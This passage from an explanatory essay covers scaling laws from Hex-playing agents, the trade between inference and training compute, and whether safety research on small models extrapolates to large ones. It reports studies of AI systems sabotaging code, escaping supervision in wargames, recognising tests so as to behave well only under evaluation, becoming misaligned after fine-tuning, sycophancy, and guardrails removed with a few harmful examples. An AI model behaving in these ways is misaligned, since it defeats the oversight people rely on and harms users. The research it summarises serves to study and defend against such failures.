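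There was also a limit to how far search could make up for a weak network, because each agent's rating flattened out as its search grew. Neumann and Gros ran a related test on Connect Four, in which every agent had the same compute per move, so larger networks had to search less. Larger networks did better up to a certain size, beyond which making them larger no longer helped. That size was greater when the agents had more compute per move.

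### The same trade-off in language models

The side result became important for language models in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better when allowed to write more. Jones's term for the compute used while answering is "test-time compute", but most of the AI literature uses "inference compute".

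Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* draws on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson of ways to trade training compute against inference compute. With tree search, a developer can cut one by up to about 40-fold by increasing the other 40-fold, but this option suddenly disappears as a model approaches perfect performance. The widest range comes from generating many answers and checking them automatically, as with computer programs that have to pass a test, where a million times more inference compute can replace a thousand times more training compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each method to reduce one kind of compute about tenfold in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than tenfold.

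Epoch AI used this tradeoff to argue that AI companies should use similar amounts of compute for training models and for running them. If a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving customers, training with ten times more compute and serving with ten times less would reduce the total from 101 units to 20 while keeping the same quality. In general, if increasing training compute by β factors of ten can replace α factors of ten at test time, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α + β). Jones's ratio has β = 1 and α of about 1.18, because 15 is about 1.18 factors of ten, so it would give 54 percent of compute to training and 46 percent to running the model. The training share stays near half unless α and β are very different.

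More worryingly, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra test-time compute might let a model below a legal threshold for training compute perform like one far above it. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act, for example, is 10^25 FLOP. Ord cites Jones, along with Villalobos and Atkinson, for the claim that using ten times more test-time compute is often equivalent to increasing training compute by between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude, and suggests 0.7 as a working figure. Jones's own ratio is about 0.85, so this is a fair reading of his results. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal test-time compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. That increase is far outside the range of the Hex data, where the largest search was 512 times the smallest.

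Ord has since credited Jones and Epoch AI with a steeper rate, in which it takes 1,000 times more test-time compute to match 100 times more training compute. Jones's paper doesn't support that rate. At its rate of 15 times more test-time compute for every 10 times more training compute, matching 100 times more training would take 225 times more test-time compute. Ord's figure may come from Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, which says that 10 to 1,000 times more test-time compute can match 10 to 100 times more training compute, since the top ends of those ranges are the numbers he gives.

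Newer measurements on language models are surprisingly close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 percent, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, and those trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 factors of ten, which would be 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

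Some of this must be luck. It is one score on one test, and the models come from developers who trained them differently. The number of tokens also isn't an exact measure of compute. A model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token, so the exchange rate in FLOP was probably lower than 14.

The rate also varies a lot from task to task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. The larger model generally made better use of extra tokens on the harder tests, where a developer would most want to replace training with thinking time. In every period since 2024, scores stopped improving beyond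 some number of tokens. That number has mostly grown, but a model with little training still stops benefiting from more time at some point, much as Jones's weaker Hex agents did.

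## Can cheap experiments on small systems make large ones safer?

Jones trained his networks to win at Hex, which is easy to measure from match results. The dangerous behaviours Harris has in mind are harder to measure. Developers don't train models to deceive people or escape supervision, and there is no agreed score for either. Harris's inference works only if such behaviour changes with scale in a regular way and the pattern shows up in models that are cheap to study.

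In a 2020 comment on LessWrong, Jones complained that much safety research seemed likely to help make "a hypothetical kind of AI safe" rather than the kind that companies were building. In reply, one reader imagined a small organisation in 2010 that worked on aligning scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs. The reader suggested that it might have attracted talent and money with early results, but that much of its work would have been of little use once deep learning took over.

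In the same thread, Jones mentioned the story of the drunkard who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He said he could never decide whether the lesson was to search under the streetlight or in the dark. Someone replied that the lesson was to build better streetlights, which fairly describes what researchers have since tried to do with small models.

### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

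In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied supervision much as Jones studied Hex. They had language models play games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to get away with something and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. They then compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

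Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model reached some minimum ability, then climb in a straight line, then level off once the model had nothing left to learn. Jones's Hex agents showed the same pattern as their compute grew. Engels and colleagues found the pattern in a simple counting game, then moved on to four games that resemble real supervision. The last column below gives the chance that supervision succeeds when the system at the top is 400 points more capable than the first supervisor.

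| Game | The Guard's job | What happens as models become more capable | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
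| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

These rates allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point lead in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard wins half the time. With one model in between, the Guard has a 200-point lead at each stage and wins 76 percent of the time, so both stages succeed 58 percent of the time. With four stages, this falls to 52 percent. Extra stages help only if the Guard has a lead at equal ability. With no such lead, a single stage succeeds 9 percent of the time, and two stages both succeed 6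 percent of the time.

Wargames has the lowest success rate despite having the trends a supervisor would want, presumably because the Guards start so far behind. The ratings can also rise for reasons that have little to do with deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked. They were no better at getting a working program past the Guard, so it would have been a mistake to treat their rising ratings as a forecast of deceptiveness.

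### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A model that gives out dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests will usually look safe in a test of a thousand requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. This Jones is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not Andy Jones.

They measured the probability that each request would get a harmful answer, which is often tiny but above zero, instead of recording only whether it did. They then worked out how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in a hundred has a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 and then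 1.8. The worst request in 100,000 would therefore get a harmful answer about one time in 60.

Erik Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the model was to give the instructions in response to the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands, although that matters less when the forecast and actual probabilities are both tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical approach.

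This greatly reduces the resources a test needs, but the model stays the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes laws for scaling with attack effort from laws for scaling with model size, and most of what Harris wanted needs laws for model size.

### Reproducing a failure in small models

Researchers have also used small models to study emergent misalignment. A model that is fine-tuned (trained further after it is finished) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. These experiments take little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Jones used 500 card-hours on Hex, which is enough time for 400 of the longest runs, though those runs used more expensive cards than his.

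*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers full, mini and nano models. Harmful behaviour rose sharply in all of them after bad training and fell partly or fully after corrective training. The models' descriptions of their own intentions changed along with their behaviour. This is good evidence for Harris's hope, because someone who can afford only the smallest model can still produce the failure and test a repair.

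The severity is harder to predict. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained 13 models on insecure code and found that larger ones became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. But this correlation came mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters. The smallest, with 4 and 8 billion, barely changed, and one with 20 billion became slightly less misaligned. An earlier study of models between 1 and 32 billion parameters had found no significant effect of size, so someone working only with small models could easily have concluded that size didn't matter.

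Thirteen models from different developers is a small, mixed sample, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, which had one of the largest effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites a cleaner comparison within the Qwen3 family. After training on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter version gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time, and the 8-billion version between 0 and 9 percent. The threshold seems to depend on the training data as well as the model.

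### Trends that change direction

A threshold at least doesn't change the direction of the trend. The evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, is worse for extrapolation. Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, which they connected to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen test questions in training. Nine months later, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no simple law within that family or within Google's Gemma 2.

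The later paper's measurements come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen 2.5, the best score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion. Extending a straight line through those two points (with size on a logarithmic scale) gives about 0.83 at 7 billion, but the actual score was 0.690, the lowest in the family. In Gemma 2, the score fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. These results show that a trend across several families can disappear within each one. They don't show that large Gemma models are easier to fool, because a probe only measures whether the information is easy to read, and a larger model could store it differently.

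As models in the same family get larger, one failure can become rarer while another becomes more common. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a comparison of Qwen models that read images. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, their use of language shortcuts (roughly, answering from the wording and not the picture) fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent, while visual sycophancy (going along with the user despite what the picture shows) rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent. Whether the larger model counts as safer therefore depends on which failure the researcher measures.

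Developers' choices after the main training can also matter more than size. In *aiXamine* (2026), models built on the same base but with different later training often differed more in safety than models from different companies. Size still mattered within a family, and very small models seemed unable to learn complex safety behaviour. A law fitted to one company's small models would therefore apply to its large ones only if the company trained them in the same way. Even then, a user could undo the safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails.

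### Are sudden abilities real?

The best-known objection to learning from small models is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models scored close to chance and models above a certain size did far better. They called these abilities emergent. If such abilities are common, experiments on small models won't reveal what a large one can do.

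Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring, which can make steady improvement in the underlying skill look like a jump. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no partial credit. A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time solves the task 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token it solves the task 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it solves it 60 percent of the time.

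This reply is right about the arithmetic, and it suggests forecasting by extrapolating a quantity that changes smoothly. Erik Jones and colleagues did this when they replaced a yes-or-no result with a probability. But the jump still matters in practice, since a cyberattack that needs ten correct steps is harmless until all ten work. So far, the choice of metric also explains sudden jumps much better than reversals. A smoother score doesn't help with evaluation awareness, for example, because the probe's score was already smooth and still changed direction.

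### Do safety researchers need the largest models?

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that safety research needs frontier models. The company expects many of the most serious problems to arise only in systems near human ability, and says that some safety methods, such as having models debate or criticise each other, work only when the models are capable enough. It accepts that this creates a conflict, because building frontier models may speed up the race it is worried about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells such models.

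The results on emergent misalignment support the argument, because the largest effects came from models that are expensive to train and run. The work on rare failures also supports it. That work used base versions of Claude and a variant trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, so outsiders could have copied the method but not run it on those models. After the podcast, Andy Jones moved from working on small networks to a frontier company, Anthropic, and says he was one of the first researchers it hired.

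But the choice is less stark than it was in 2021, when an independent researcher could send questions to GPT-3 but couldn't download it or examine its insides. Anyone can now download much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters and was the largest model in the insecure-code experiment. Someone else has already paid to train these models, and training was the cost that worried Harris.

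Running and modifying such a model is still expensive. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3.1's parameters need more memory than eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards have, and fine-tuning needs more still. Researchers who download a finished model also usually can't see its training data or repeat its training with one thing changed, so small models remain the practical way to study how a behaviour develops.

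The forum post *structural proxies* points out that safety researchers want to study superhuman AI but have no access to it. Even the companies don't have the systems that worry people most, so Anthropic's researchers also have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones. Their systems are closer to superhuman AI than anything that runs on a single graphics card, but a change of direction like the one in Qwen could mislead them too.

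### Steady progress, sudden replacement

Smooth curves can also have abrupt consequences, as Jones argued in *Horses*, a five-minute talk he gave in summer 2025 and published that December. Steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years, this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. In his words, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." The example fits less well than it seems to, because most of the horses were replaced by petrol and diesel engines, not the steam engines he starts with.

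His second example is chess, where he says computers gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. He also says a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90 percent ten years later. These figures are inconsistent. A 90 percent score means a lead of about 382 points. Ten years at 50 points a year would leave the grandmaster 118 points behind, with an expected score of about 34 percent. Falling to 10 percent takes a swing of 763 points, or about 15 years at that rate. The starting point is also doubtful, because IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. His general point still holds, because going from clear favourite to clear underdog in 15 years is quick compared with 40 years of progress.

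Jones's third example is his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Claude became good enough to answer some of them that December. Six months later, staff were getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Only about 3,200 of those can be questions that people used to answer, so new employees were mostly asking Claude questions they would never have asked a colleague. Jones says answering questions was only part of his job, but he expects people to have much less time than the two decades horses had.

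One reader on LessWrong applied the same reasoning to dangerous skills, arguing that even if an AI system became only slightly more intelligent every day, it would go from sometimes outwitting people to doing so reliably in a fairly short period. Jones's Hex results give a rough sense of how short. At the slope he measured, an agent needs about 31 times the compute to go from winning 10 percent of games against a fixed opponent to winning 90 percent. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds for leading language models, that takes a little over two years. Nobody knows whether persuasion or hacking improves with compute at a similar rate.

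Researchers dispute whether abilities arrive this way across the economy. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. That could take workers by surprise if it held for most jobs. MIT FutureTech presents its research as overturning this view, and notes that AI still fails at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

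The two views conflict less than they seem to. New employees' questions are all of roughly one kind, so a model that can answer some of them will soon answer most. Tasks across an economy vary widely in difficulty, so models' average success rate can rise slowly even if each task takes only a couple of years to pass from people to models. Danger may be closer to the first case, since a single skill such as hacking could be enough to cause serious harm.
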